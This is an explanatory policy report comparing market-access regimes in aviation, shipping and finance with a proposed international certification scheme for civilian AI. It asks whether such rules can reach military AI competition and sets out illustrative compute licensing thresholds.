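# Can civilian AI governance reach military AI competition?

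## What is the question, and what counts as civilian and military AI?

In aviation, shipping and finance, states enforce some international standards by controlling who may enter their markets. Aviation is the clearest example. In June 2025 the European Commission, the executive of the European Union, barred every airline certified in Tanzania from flying to the EU, without judging them individually. The EU transport commissioner cited "serious deficiencies in national aviation oversight", according to Aviation Week's *Tanzania added to the EU Air Safety List due to lack of safety standards*. Under the Commission's *EU Air Safety List*, such failures by a country's safety authority can get all of its airlines banned, including well-run ones. KT Press, in *All Tanzanian, Congolese Airlines Banned From EU Skies* (2026), counted 154 banned airlines, of which 126 came from 16 countries whose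 authorities the Commission considers inadequate. A state can also get its airlines off the list by improving its oversight, as Kyrgyzstan did in June 2026, when the Commission removed all Kyrgyz carriers (WAM, *European Commission updates EU Air Safety List*, 2026).

Such a finding could not ground the Tanzanian air force. The *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1944), the treaty behind international aviation rules, applies only to civil aircraft and excludes "state aircraft", meaning those in military, customs or police service. Foreign governments can still turn away a military plane, because it needs permission to enter their airspace. But the EU can't put pressure on an air force by shutting it out of a market, as it can with an airline, because an air force doesn't depend on selling tickets.

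Some researchers want to govern AI the way states govern airlines. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) proposed creating an International AI Organization (IAIO), which would certify whether a state's AI rules and enforcement meet an international standard. Participating states would close their markets to AI from places without a certificate. The proposal covers only civilian AI. Yet the same researchers write that militaries control most of humanity's most dangerous capabilities, and that competition among militaries can become much more severe than competition among firms. The question is whether rules enforced through market access can affect military competition in AI, or whether that competition needs a different kind of agreement.

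### Who builds the system, and for what

The answer depends partly on where the line between civilian and military AI falls. Trager and colleagues count every AI system as civilian unless it is "built under the direct authority of the state" for a sensitive purpose, such as the work of armed forces or intelligence services. A fraud detector built by a tax office is therefore civilian, because its purpose is not sensitive. So is an extremely powerful chatbot that a private company trains for the public.

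Military AI is AI built for or used by armed forces. Its uses range from logistics and intelligence analysis to weapons. Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action, are one part of it and get most of the attention.

Those definitions sort systems by builder and purpose, rather than by a model's size, architecture or capabilities. They also overlap, because one depends on who built the system and the other depends on who uses it as well. Trager and colleagues are slightly inconsistent on this point, since their formal definition is about building, while their main text bases the distinction on the context in which people apply the technology. The two tests classify most systems the same way, but three cases show where they differ.

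A model that ranks emergency patients by how urgently they need a doctor is civilian AI when a company builds it and a hospital runs it. It would still be civilian if a health ministry had built it, since triage is not a sensitive purpose in the relevant sense. If an army medical corps installs the same software, unchanged, in a field hospital, it is also military AI because armed forces are using it.

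A language model that a private firm builds for general sale and a defence ministry then buys is a harder case, because it is civilian by origin but military by use. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic partnered in late 2024 with Palantir, a data-analysis contractor, to bring its Claude models to US intelligence and defence work, and in July 2025 announced an agreement with the US Department of Defense worth up to $200 million. *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology* (Sullivan, 2026) reports that Google, OpenAI and xAI got contracts with the same ceiling. On 27 February 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a national security risk because of limits the company had placed on military use. Less than a day later, Sullivan writes, the US military reportedly used Claude as it began operations in Iran.

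A targeting system built under a military contract is plainly military in purpose, since the ministry sets the requirements and the contractor builds the system to find things to strike. Israel's Lavender and Habsora show how much such systems can speed up war. Sullivan reports that they helped the Israeli military go from identifying 50 targets a year in Gaza to 100 a day, though outsiders cannot establish how accurate the systems are. However, the parts of a targeting system may not be military. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* describes how systems of this kind have grown from narrow image recognition into broad command software that also handles data integration and planning. A contractor who needs a language model for that software can buy one off the shelf.

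The off-the-shelf part matters most for frontier AI. Frontier AI means general-purpose models that are trained on broad data, are at the leading edge of capability, and are capable enough to pose risks to public safety. Private firms build most of them. Trager and colleagues cite figures showing that US firms invested about $47 billion in AI in 2022, while the US government invested about $3 billion. Those figures are old, but the Pentagon's 2025 contracts fit the same pattern, since they went to companies for models they had already developed.

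### Does the line mean anything?

A technology is dual-use when people can put it to both civilian and military purposes. Nuclear fission is the standard example. For AI, *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) recounts how researchers at a small drug company used AI techniques to search for toxic molecules and within hours had 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX. Much ordinary AI research is also dual-use. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) notes that work on computer vision or language processing advances both civilian and military products, and lists autonomy, faster decisions, cyber operations, targeting, and command and control as likely military applications.

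*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) goes as far as calling it "structurally impossible" to restrict military AI while permitting civilian AI, because the two are one technology in different settings. It argues that nuclear technology has at least some physical separation, since civilian reactors run on low-enriched uranium while a bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. AI, it argues, has no equivalent because the same models, training methods and hardware serve both purposes.

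The premise is largely right for general-purpose models. An inspector who had a language model's complete weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, could not tell from them whether the next user would be a hospital or an army. But the conclusion does not follow from that alone, because many laws depend on how a thing is used. In aviation, for example, the same type of transport plane can carry tourists or troops, and the *Convention on International Civil Aviation* makes an aircraft's status depend on its service. The distinction is not always clear even in aviation. *Secretariat Study on "Civil/State Aircraft"*, from the UN's civil aviation agency, ICAO, records a complaint by the international pilots' federation that states were not applying the rule uniformly. Still, civil aviation has operated under it since 1947.

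AI is harder than aircraft to classify as civilian or military by use. A plane flies one mission at a time, but a firm can copy a model in minutes and serve a hospital and an army simultaneously, so the label has to apply to each deployment rather than to the model. A rule about who may sell what in which market is still feasible, but a rule that depends on keeping separate military and civilian versions is much less so.

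### Races in the market and races between armies

In a race to the bottom, each competitor lowers its standards because it fears falling behind rivals that lower theirs. In civilian AI, this can happen among firms and among states.

Competition can lead firms to cut safety work. Suppose two companies each have a model that needs three more months of testing. A company that launches early wins customers if its rival waits, and avoids losing them if its rival launches too. Launching early is therefore the better choice for each company whatever its rival does, so both launch, even though both might have preferred that neither did. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Emery-Xu and colleagues point to Google, which said after ChatGPT's success that it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept in developing language models.

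A government that expects lax regulation to help its own companies has a reason to weaken its rules, which gives other governments a reason to follow. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that the French company Mistral raised a version of this concern when it lobbied European regulators to loosen rules on general-purpose AI so that European firms could catch up. One remark by Google and one lobbying campaign do not establish how strong either race is, but the incentive is real. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that where this incentive shapes behavior, shared norms may not last, and someone has to supply rewards and penalties. Losing access to a large market is one such penalty, which explains much of the aviation model's appeal.

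Armies adopt AI to gain an advantage over a particular rival rather than to sell it, and even a small advantage can matter a great deal if it decides who sees or shoots first. Sullivan contrasts this with health care, where AI tools are mature but doctors hesitate to use them, partly because they may be liable for harm if they rely on a tool that is not yet standard practice. In the armed forces, much of the pressure is to adopt AI quickly. The Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy, which he quotes, directs the department to treat moving too slowly as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning systems that do not quite do what people intend.

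Military competition also leaves less room for everyone to gain. Several AI companies can prosper together if the market grows, but two rival armies cannot both be stronger than the other. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) draws this contrast, though it says only that zero-sum logic "may not" apply to the same extent outside national security. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, finds that scholars tend to reject "arms race" as a description of AI competition in general but do warn of arms race dynamics around military uses of AI. The difference between civilian and military competition is one of degree, because governments also want a strong AI industry for strategic reasons, which already makes some of the competition between companies a competition between states.

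Another difference is that military competition can arise even when no state wants an advantage. In a security dilemma, one state takes steps for its own safety, those steps make others less safe, and they respond in kind. For example, a country might install AI along its border to detect an invasion sooner. Its neighbour sees faster targeting and cannot be sure that the purpose is defensive, so it speeds up its own programme and perhaps tests it less. Both countries are then in more danger, even though both governments acted out of caution.

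They could agree to stop, but each would want to know that the other had stopped. Checking that another party is keeping an agreement is called verification. For nuclear technology, states make commitments under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the International Atomic Energy Agency checks that they keep them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats this arrangement as a leading precedent for AI. Verification can harm the party being inspected. Emery-Xu and colleagues observe that explosives still work after an inspector has counted them, whereas a digital arsenal loses its value once a rival has seen what it contains. Airline regulators rarely face this problem, because an airline can keep operating after an inspector reads its maintenance records.

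### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Arguments about whether civilian governance can restrain military AI tend to slide between three different statements:

1. Market access rules can govern civilian AI.
2. Market access rules cannot govern military AI directly.
3. Market access rules have no effect on military AI at all.

A person can accept any of these without accepting the one after it, and each needs its own evidence.

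Whether market access rules can govern civilian AI depends mostly on whether the markets are valuable enough and whether a regulator can tell which products contain AI from an uncertified country. Trager and colleagues think such a regime is feasible. Emery-Xu and colleagues, whose paper shares an author with theirs, are more doubtful about national standards under racing conditions. They suggest that such standards may work only on top of a non-proliferation regime, which stops a technology from spreading to new holders while those who have it keep it. Military rivalry could therefore make the civilian scheme fail even if nobody tried to apply it to an army.

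The claim that these rules cannot govern military AI *directly* means that a certifier's finding could not bind a defence ministry as it binds a company. Emery-Xu and colleagues judge national standards hard to enforce against secretive defence establishments, and add that firms are vulnerable to domestic and international law in a way states are not. Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, exclude systems that states build for military or intelligence purposes because they expect those to need a distinct approach. This choice of scope shows that their proposal was not meant to bind armies, but it does not show that market access rules could never do so.

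The claim that civilian governance has no effect is much stronger than the claim about direct control, and does not follow from it. If armed forces buy models from companies, then rules on those companies may shape what the armed forces get. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts that military systems will have the same weaknesses as any other AI. If a civilian regulator makes a developer fix a flaw, the fix may therefore also reach the military's copy, unless the defense ministry orders a version without it. Trager and colleagues argue more broadly that civilian governance can influence military AI indirectly, because civilian technology and supply chains underlie most military technology. A single case of indirect influence would be enough to refute the claim of no effect. It would not show that civilian rules slow military competition,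 because an army has less reason to hesitate before fielding a more reliable model.

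## How do aviation, shipping and finance make market access depend on compliance?

ICAO sets the rules for civil aviation, the International Maritime Organization (IMO) for shipping, and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) for action against money laundering. All three audit states, but no international body can ground an airline, detain a ship or cut off a bank. Other states, and sometimes private firms, decide what to do about a bad audit result.

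| | Aviation | Shipping | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard | ICAO | IMO | FATF |
| Who faces the audit | The state's aviation authority | The state, as keeper of a ship register and as owner of ports and coasts | The state's laws, regulators, police and courts |
| Who punishes | Foreign regulators, such as those of the US and the EU | Port authorities | Foreign banks and governments |
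| What exclusion costs | Routes, partnerships and passengers | Delay, detention, closed ports | Slower payments, lost investment |

### Aviation

ICAO has 193 member states. Its council adopts minimum standards in areas such as pilot licensing, aircraft maintenance and accident investigation, with help from technical panels that draw on industry expertise. These standards are not strictly binding, because a state can opt out of one by notifying ICAO that its own practice differs.

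The 1944 convention also requires states to recognise each other's certificates for aircraft and crew, but only if the requirements behind those certificates match or exceed ICAO's minimum standards. Under Chinese law, for example, a foreign crew licence is valid only if it meets ICAO standards, as Trager and colleagues note. A state that drops below the minimum therefore loses its right to have other countries accept its certificates.

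ICAO audits states rather than airlines. Its auditors check whether a state has aviation laws, a regulator with real powers, enough trained inspectors, and a working system for fixing the problems they find. ICAO publishes each state's level of compliance. If the auditors doubt that a state can properly oversee its airlines, airports or air traffic services, they can record a "significant safety concern", which other regulators notice.

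ICAO's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge* puts the worldwide average audit score for 2025 at 69 per cent, which is an improvement but still unimpressive. The main weaknesses are in resolving known safety issues, keeping enough qualified technical staff, and carrying out continuing inspections. The score measures how well states supervise aviation, so it does not mean that 31 per cent of flights are unsafe. But it does show that an audit alone leaves many states well short of the standard.

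The US also assesses countries itself. Since 1992 its aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), has put them into two categories. A country is in Category 1 if its aviation authority meets ICAO standards and in Category 2 if it does not, for example because it lacks the necessary laws or trained inspectors. Airlines from Category 2 countries cannot start flying to the US. Those that already fly there can keep their existing routes, under closer inspection, but cannot add new ones. US airlines also have to stop selling seats under their own flight numbers on these airlines' planes, a practice called codesharing.

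The EU's air safety list, which shut out all of Tanzania's airlines, is stricter because a full ban stops existing flights as well as new ones. The Commission, advised by experts from the member states, can instead ban a single airline or only some of its aircraft. It also lists airlines that have never flown to Europe, which warns travellers who might book flights with them elsewhere.

Mexico shows how the American version works. The FAA reviewed Mexico's aviation agency between October 2020 and February 2021, found that it fell short of ICAO's minimum standards in several areas, and downgraded the country to Category 2 on 25 May 2021. Mexican airlines kept their existing US routes but could not open new ones while travel was recovering from the pandemic. US airlines faced no such limit on flights to Mexico. However, Delta had to remove its flight numbers from flights operated by its partner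 Aeroméxico, which made those seats harder to sell to Americans.

Mexico's government accepted technical help from the FAA, and the Mexican Congress amended the country's aviation law in spring 2023. The FAA restored Mexico's Category 1 rating on 14 September 2023, almost 28 months after the downgrade. The downgrade put pressure on airlines, but the government had to act because airlines could not hire government inspectors or change the law.

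This looks like a success, with two qualifications. The FAA had already downgraded Mexico once, in July 2010, and restored its rating about four months later, so the earlier improvement did not last. The penalty also did little harm to the country that imposed it, because US airlines could carry passengers whom their Mexican rivals could not. The FAA need not have acted for that reason, but a regulator finds it easier to punish when its own industry does not suffer, and the punished country has some reason to suspect its motives.

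One country's decision can also influence others. In 2015 a Russian charter flight crashed in the Sinai desert shortly after leaving Sharm el-Sheikh in Egypt, and the UK stopped all flights to and from that airport. Trager and colleagues, drawing on an interview with a senior British aviation official, explain that other countries may consider such a decision when making their own. ICAO may then investigate and propose repairs, but it is not the enforcer.

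### Shipping

An airline normally registers its planes in its home country, but a shipowner has much more choice. A Greek owner can register a tanker in Liberia, which makes Liberia the flag state. Liberian law then applies on board, and Liberia is responsible for certifying that the ship is safe. Many countries open their registers to foreign owners in return for fees. Critics call these registrations flags of convenience, because owners can shop around for low taxes, cheap crews and undemanding inspectors.

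Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register more than two fifths of the world's merchant tonnage, and private companies based in Virginia run the Liberian and Marshallese registers. This arrangement encourages registers to lower their standards, since a strict register can lose customers to a lax one.

The IMO's conventions set minimum standards for ship construction and safety equipment, pollution, and crew training, but exempt warships. Its audits of member states have been compulsory since 2016. The IMO has no enforcement powers, but Trager and colleagues describe its audit findings as highly motivating for states. If a state stops complying with key standards, foreign ports can detain its ships or turn them away. Ships from other countries can also face costly inspections and delays after calling at its ports.

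Most of the enforcement happens in ports. Under port state control, an inspector boards a foreign ship and checks its certificates first. If the papers or the ship's condition raise doubts, the inspector looks more closely, perhaps at the lifeboats, the fire pumps or the crew's hours of rest. The crew may have to fix minor defects before leaving or by a set date. If the ship is unfit to sail, the port detains it until the owner repairs it. A detained ship earns nothing while its port charges mount, and one with repeated detentions can lose access to every port in a region.

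Port states coordinate through regional agreements, so that a ship cannot escape a bad record by sailing to the next country. Under the oldest of these, the Paris Memorandum of 1982, European countries and Canada carry out roughly 17,000 inspections a year. In 2023 and 2024 they detained the ship in about 4 per cent of inspections.

The 4 per cent figure shows that detention is a real threat, at several hundred ships a year in one region. It does not measure the share of all ships that are dangerous, because inspectors pick out risky ships more often. The rate has stayed between about 3 and 4 per cent for most of the past decade, which could mean that ships have not improved, or that they have improved while inspectors have got better at finding the bad ones.

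Port states also apply the main conventions to ships from countries that never signed them. Without this rule, an owner could avoid a convention by choosing the flag of a country outside it. The Paris scheme ranks flags by how often inspectors detain their ships, and ships under poorly ranked flags are inspected more often. Liberia and the Marshall Islands both rank well. Port inspections seem to have changed what registers compete on, because a register with low fees is still a poor choice for an owner if its ships keep getting stopped.

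But the system depends on ships needing to use ports that inspect them properly. After Western countries imposed sanctions on Russian oil in 2022, a large fleet of mostly old tankers took over much of the trade. Western governments pressed ship registers to expel these tankers, and some, including Panama's, did. Some of the tankers then claimed flags they had no right to fly. The number of falsely flagged vessels in the IMO's ship database more than doubled during 2025, to more than 450, most of them tankers.

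Detaining a ship can change little. In April 2025 Estonia stopped the tanker *Kiwala* on its way to a Russian port. Its claimed flag was Djibouti's, but it was not on Djibouti's register. Estonian inspectors found dozens of defects and let it go later that month. In September French forces boarded the same ship in the Atlantic, now named the *Boracay* and with Benin's as its claimed flag. It sailed on within days.

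A tanker like this loads in Russia and unloads in countries that have not joined the sanctions, so closing European ports to it achieves little. Using the registers for foreign policy can also push ships out of the safety system, because a ship that loses its registration over sanctions also loses the flag state that was supposed to check its hull and crew.

### Finance

The G7 governments set up FATF in 1989 without a treaty, and its forty recommendations are not legally binding. Under them, states should make money laundering a crime, have banks check who their customers are and report suspicious transactions, and make sure the authorities can find out who really owns a company. More than 200 jurisdictions have committed to the recommendations, most through regional bodies that work with FATF.

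Experts from other countries carry out the audits, known as mutual evaluations, and give two sets of marks. Technical compliance covers whether a country has the laws and powers that the recommendations call for. Effectiveness covers whether those laws and powers work, judged against eleven intended outcomes. A country that passes a law making banks report suspicious transfers can get full technical marks for it straight away, but should do badly on effectiveness if the banks then report almost nothing or the police ignore the reports.

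FATF can place countries with serious failings on one of two lists. A country on the grey list has agreed to fix its failings by set deadlines while FATF monitors it. FATF asks all states to apply extra checks to countries on the black list and, in the worst cases, countermeasures such as restricting dealings with their banks. Myanmar joined Iran and North Korea on the black list in October 2022.

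FATF does not ask for such measures against grey-listed countries. Many foreign banks become more cautious anyway, because customers from a listed country take longer to check and a mistake can lead to a large fine. Private firms therefore impose much of the penalty without a government having to order it.

Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated the cost in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper. They studied 89 emerging and developing countries between 2000 and 2017, using machine learning to choose which other influences on capital flows to control for. They found that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by 7.6 per cent of GDP on average. Foreign direct investment alone fell by about 3 per cent of GDP.

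Those effects are enormous, and there is reason to doubt their size. FATF lists countries whose institutions have problems, and investors may be leaving because of those problems rather than because of the listing. Statistical controls can remove only the differences that researchers have measured. Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki (2016) had earlier used records from SWIFT, the network through which banks send each other payment instructions, and found that listed countries received 7 to 10 per cent fewer payments from abroad, while the payments they sent did not clearly change. This also suggests that listing harms countries, but it cannot confirm the larger estimate because it measures the number of payments, not their value.

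Averages also hide a lot of variation. Investors will put up with extra paperwork if they want to be in a country badly enough. The United Arab Emirates was on the grey list from March 2022 to February 2024, yet in 2022 it attracted about $23 billion in foreign direct investment, then a national record.

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine tested whether FATF could act against a major power. A year later, on 24 February 2023, FATF suspended Russia's membership on the grounds that the war went against FATF's core principles. Russia lost its place in FATF's meetings, but it still had to follow the standards and remained in the regional body for Eurasia. Ukraine repeatedly asked FATF to blacklist Russia, citing among other things its dealings with Iran and North Korea, but by the end of 2025 FATF had put Russia on neither its blacklist nor its grey list.

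FATF suspended Russia for reasons other than its audit results, but its members could not agree to list the country, which was the penalty that would have hurt. FATF decides by consensus, and its members include China and India, which have kept trading with Russia. The case for listing was also harder to make because FATF's 2019 evaluation of Russia had been fairly favourable. Russia's heavy financial costs come mainly from sanctions that the US, the EU and their allies imposed on their own authority.

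In April 2022 the FAA lowered Russia's air safety rating to Category 2 and the EU banned 21 Russian airlines, after Russia let its carriers keep flying hundreds of foreign-owned planes without valid safety certificates. But Western countries had already closed their airspace to Russian airlines, so there was little market access left to withdraw.

### How good is the record?

Advocates of using these regimes as a model for AI cite two success figures that provide little evidence of whether market access rules work. Civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, and compliance with FATF's standards rose from 36 per cent in 2012 to 76 per cent in 2022.

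The risk per flight has fallen by far more than the drop from 41 to 23 suggests, because that comparison ignores the number of flights. Airlines made 38.09 million scheduled departures in 2019, according to the Flight Safety Foundation (2022). Civil aviation was tiny by comparison in 1944, when much of the world was at war.

It is harder to establish how much the regime has improved safety. The convention took effect in 1947. The Flight Safety Foundation's *2021 Safety Report* (2022), which tracks fatal accidents from 1946, dates the steady decline in their five-year average only to the early 1990s. The decline began around when the FAA started assessing foreign states, but several years before ICAO made its safety audits compulsory in 1999 and well before the first EU list in 2006. This timing is consistent with the American penalties having some effect. But aircraft also got much better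 at warning pilots about terrain and other planes during those decades, and the two causes cannot be separated using accident counts alone.

The totals also depend heavily on what people count. For 2019, the Dutch consultancy To70 counted 86 accidents involving large commercial planes, 8 of them fatal, or one fatal accident every 5.58 million flights (Claims Journal, 2020). The Aviation Safety Network counted 20 fatal accidents that year, or one per nearly 2 million flights (Flight Safety Foundation). ICAO found that fatal accidents fell from 10 in 2024 to 4 in 2025, while figures published by Avionews show a rise from 7 to 8. Both counts show more deaths in 2025 than in 2024, largely because a single crash killed 260 people. Comparing two chosen years is a poor way to judge a safety regime when one crash can change the result so much.

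The threat of losing access to foreign markets does little to prevent accidents involving small planes on domestic routes. The Aviation Safety Network counted 20 fatal accidents in 2019, of which 11 happened in North America, including 5 in remote or rugged parts of Canada and Alaska.

The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, showed that a well-staffed regulator with good laws can still make a disastrous judgement about one aircraft. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) attributes the crashes partly to excessive reliance on Boeing to certify its own work. The regulator that relied on Boeing was the FAA, which grades the regulators of other countries. After the second crash, China was the first to ground the plane, and many other countries did so before the FAA. At that point, their ability to judge the plane independently probably mattered more than any audit of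 the US system. In 2020 Congress limited self-certification of safety-critical systems and strengthened protection for whistleblowers.

The FATF figure measures technical compliance, so it shows that countries have passed more of the required laws. The two percentages may not measure quite the same thing, because FATF rewrote its standards in 2012 and its assessment method soon after. FATF's own 2022 review was much less encouraging about whether the laws work. About half of the countries it assessed had the laws needed to find out who really owns companies, but only 9 per cent were effective at doing so.

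The way FATF updates its ratings may widen this gap. A country that passes a new law can usually have its technical rating revised within a few years, but its effectiveness rating normally stays the same until the next full evaluation. A finance minister who wants better ratings soon therefore has more reason to change the law than to improve policing.

None of this measures how much criminal money the system stops. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize less than 1 per cent, and probably around 0.2 per cent, of the criminal money that passes through the financial system. That estimate is old and rough, and it leaves out crime that the rules deter. Still, a country can comply with most of FATF's recommendations while almost all the criminal money gets through.

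### Do penalties make treaties work?

In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) found that only treaties on trade and finance consistently worked as intended. Most others did not. The team searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records over ten years, according to the study leader's account for Democracy Without Borders. They found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties and combined the results of the 82 better ones.

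Trager and colleagues cite this study as evidence that agreements with a trade component are much likelier to achieve their aims. That goes somewhat beyond the finding, which concerns treaties *about* trade and finance. Countries that sign a treaty to lower tariffs usually want more trade, so complying gives them what they want. Under a safety agreement that uses trade as a punishment, a government must do something burdensome under threat, so the success of trade treaties may not carry over.

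The results also do not fit the three regimes well. Maritime treaties are not among the exceptions, even though port states can detain ships that break them. FATF's recommendations are not a treaty, so the good results for finance treaties do not show that the recommendations work.

The study's findings on enforcement are more relevant. Its abstract lists treaties with enforcement mechanisms among the exceptions to the general failure, alongside trade and financial laws. In a policy brief, *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman suggest that such mechanisms could make other kinds of treaty more effective. This weakly supports the general idea behind market access rules. Governments may be more willing to accept penalties in treaties they already intend to keep, in which case those treaties would do well even if the penalties had no effect. The treaties that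 researchers have chosen to evaluate may also not be typical of the more than 250,000 in the world.

### What the three regimes depend on

The threat of exclusion works only if the target wants access to the market. Mexican airlines wanted more US routes, so the FAA had something to withhold. The *Kiwala*, by contrast, had buyers who did not care about its papers. A few large markets can be enough if the target cannot easily replace them. An airline would lose a great deal, for example, by giving up both the US and the EU.

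The gatekeepers also have to be willing to act, and it helps if each can act alone. The FAA did not need a vote at ICAO to downgrade Mexico, and a port inspector does not need the IMO's permission to detain a ship. FATF needs consensus to blacklist a country, which is one reason Russia escaped it. But a state that can act alone can also misuse its power to exclude others. An agreed standard and an outside audit limit this somewhat, because the state has to explain which requirement the other failed to meet.

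Border control depends on identifying what arrives. A plane has a registration and a known operator, a bank transfer records the bank that sent it, and an inspector can examine a ship in person. Deception is possible in each case, as the false flags show, but a tanker in port is hard to hide.

Restricting market access also works only if someone can fix the problem and is rewarded for doing so. All three regimes put pressure on governments through firms that want to do business abroad, and let a country recover its standing. If exclusion were permanent, a government would have little reason to spend money on better inspectors.

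This system is easier to sustain when firms benefit from the rules. *Frontier AI Auditing* attributes aviation's exceptional safety record partly to how well the industry's interests match the public's, since a crash is terrible for an airline's business. Emery-Xu and colleagues use aviation as an example of a coordination problem, in which powerful states can set a standard and others then adopt it. They contrast this with a prisoner's dilemma, in which compliance depends much more on penalties. Shipping and finance, which have less impressive records than aviation, are closer to the prisoner's dilemma, because an owner can make money from a badly maintained ship and a bank can make money from a criminal's deposits.

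Finally, the regimes work best when the excluded country is much smaller than the markets that exclude it. Mexico changed its law to satisfy the FAA, but no foreign regulator has comparable leverage over the United States. Other countries grounded an American plane, but Congress decided how to reform American certification. Russia lost most of its access to Western aviation and finance but did not give up the policies that led to its exclusion.

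## What would such a regime for civilian AI look like?

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization (IAIO) that copies the division of labour found in aviation, shipping and finance. The IAIO does not exist, so it has no record to assess, but the proposal is detailed enough to evaluate the design.

### From minimum standards to closed markets

The regime would start with national regulators. The leading AI states would adopt licensing and liability rules at home, help other governments build similar agencies, and then negotiate a minimum standard that any state could exceed. Trager and colleagues would limit the standard to matters on which governments can agree, mainly threats to public safety, and leave questions such as privacy to each state.

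Even a minimum standard is hard to write when national laws are structured differently. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that Peru, Chile, France, Germany and Singapore rely only on outright bans for the AI practices they prohibit, while other jurisdictions allow some practices under conditions. An agreement based on one approach would not fit easily into laws based on the other. Duties to report problems also differ in whether they specify who receives the report, a deadline and a penalty. A certifier would have to decide when two such laws provide the same protection.

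The IAIO would then check whether a state has put the standard into law and can reliably enforce it, and would certify the state rather than its individual firms or models. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) proposes the more familiar alternative, in which accredited auditors certify AI systems and other countries accept the results through existing mutual recognition networks. That is fairer to careful firms in badly run countries, because the IAIO scheme would shut out every firm in a country that failed certification. But it puts little pressure on those countries' governments to improve their regulators, and that pressure is the main purpose of certifying states.

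*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) already grades jurisdictions on some of what an IAIO would examine, including whether their compliance reviews or market access rules cover foreign AI services. It bases that part of the assessment on public searches, which can show that a rule exists but reveal much less about whether anyone enforces it. FATF needs teams of foreign experts to judge enforcement, and an IAIO probably would too.

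Participating states would enforce certification through their own laws, banning the import or sale of AI products whose supply chains include an uncertified state. They could also refuse to export chips, models and other inputs to uncertified states. A state would need a certificate to buy advanced chips, but having one would not guarantee a sale, since governments also restrict exports for geopolitical reasons.

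Export controls provide leverage because chips are physical objects, and each can be in only one data centre at a time. The United States came close to a general system of conditional access in January 2025, when the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule sorting countries into groups with different access to advanced AI chips. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, just before companies had to comply.

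Smugglers also get around existing export controls. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes a network that used false shipping papers to move at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips in about seven months. It also cites DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released a strong reasoning model in January 2025 despite severe restrictions on the hardware it could buy. Export controls can slow an uncertified state's AI industry and raise its costs, but they are unlikely to stop it.

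### Making enforcement a condition of the certificate

Punishing a rule-breaker normally harms the punisher too. A government that bans a neighbour's AI products loses useful software and annoys the neighbour, while everyone benefits when the rule is kept. Each government would therefore like the others to do the punishing. This free-rider problem leaves many international rules weakly enforced.

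Trager and colleagues suggest making the trade bans part of the standard. A state that kept buying AI from an uncertified country would lose its own certificate, and with it access to all the other members. Enforcement becomes the default, and governments that want to avoid it have to change the rules together. The researchers say a similar requirement has worked well in parts of the IMO's system.

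Even with the clause, the decision to withdraw a certificate would still be political. If the IAIO's board needed broad agreement to withdraw one, a powerful state could block the decision, much as FATF's consensus rule helped keep Russia off its lists. Automatic penalties might even make the board more reluctant, because every withdrawal would have large and immediate consequences.

The other danger is that a member with a large market leaves and others follow. Suppose four members have AI markets worth 50, 20, 15 and 15, and the largest leaves. The member worth 20 can stay and trade with markets worth 30, or leave and trade with one worth 50, so it leaves. Each of the last two members can then stay and trade with a market worth 15, or leave and trade with markets worth 70. If one of the smallest members had left first instead, the member worth 20 would have stayed, because it could trade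 with markets worth 65 by staying and only 15 by leaving.

The example assumes that governments care only about trade and that outside markets stay open to anyone. Real governments also care about safety and alliances, so they might put up with some loss. But Trager and colleagues accept the basic point, warning that the exit of a key state could set off a cascade that ends the agreement or leaves only a weaker version, in which states are merely asked to adopt trade bans.

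For AI, the obvious candidate is the United States. Gomes cites figures from the research institute Epoch AI that place roughly three quarters of the world's AI cluster performance there and about 15 per cent in China. If the United States left, a member that stayed would give up its main source of computing power as well as a customer.

### Who would need a licence

Trager and colleagues give states some freedom in how to meet the standard, but outline one set of rules based on three licences. "Operations" here means the individual calculations a computer performs while training a model.

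| Licence for | Illustrative threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| A frontier model | More than 10^24 operations in training | Tell the regulator in advance about the data, training method and hardware; have the risks evaluated; control access after release |
| A firm that trains such models | A set amount of computing power, with no figure given | Show that its systems are secure and that it has kept earlier rules |
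| A data centre or its operator | More than 1,000 data-centre-quality chips | Refuse unlicensed firms and projects; account for its chips; report frontier training and high-risk uses |

The licences are meant to reinforce one another. A firm that hid a training run from its regulator would still need somewhere to carry it out, and a licensed data centre would have to turn the firm away.

The two numbers are reasonably consistent for hardware of the time. An Nvidia H100, a leading chip in 2023, can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and perhaps 40 per cent of that in a real training run. A thousand of them would take about a month to reach 10^24 operations. But xAI's cluster in Memphis opened in 2024 with about 100,000 H100s, which could cross the threshold in seven hours at the same efficiency.

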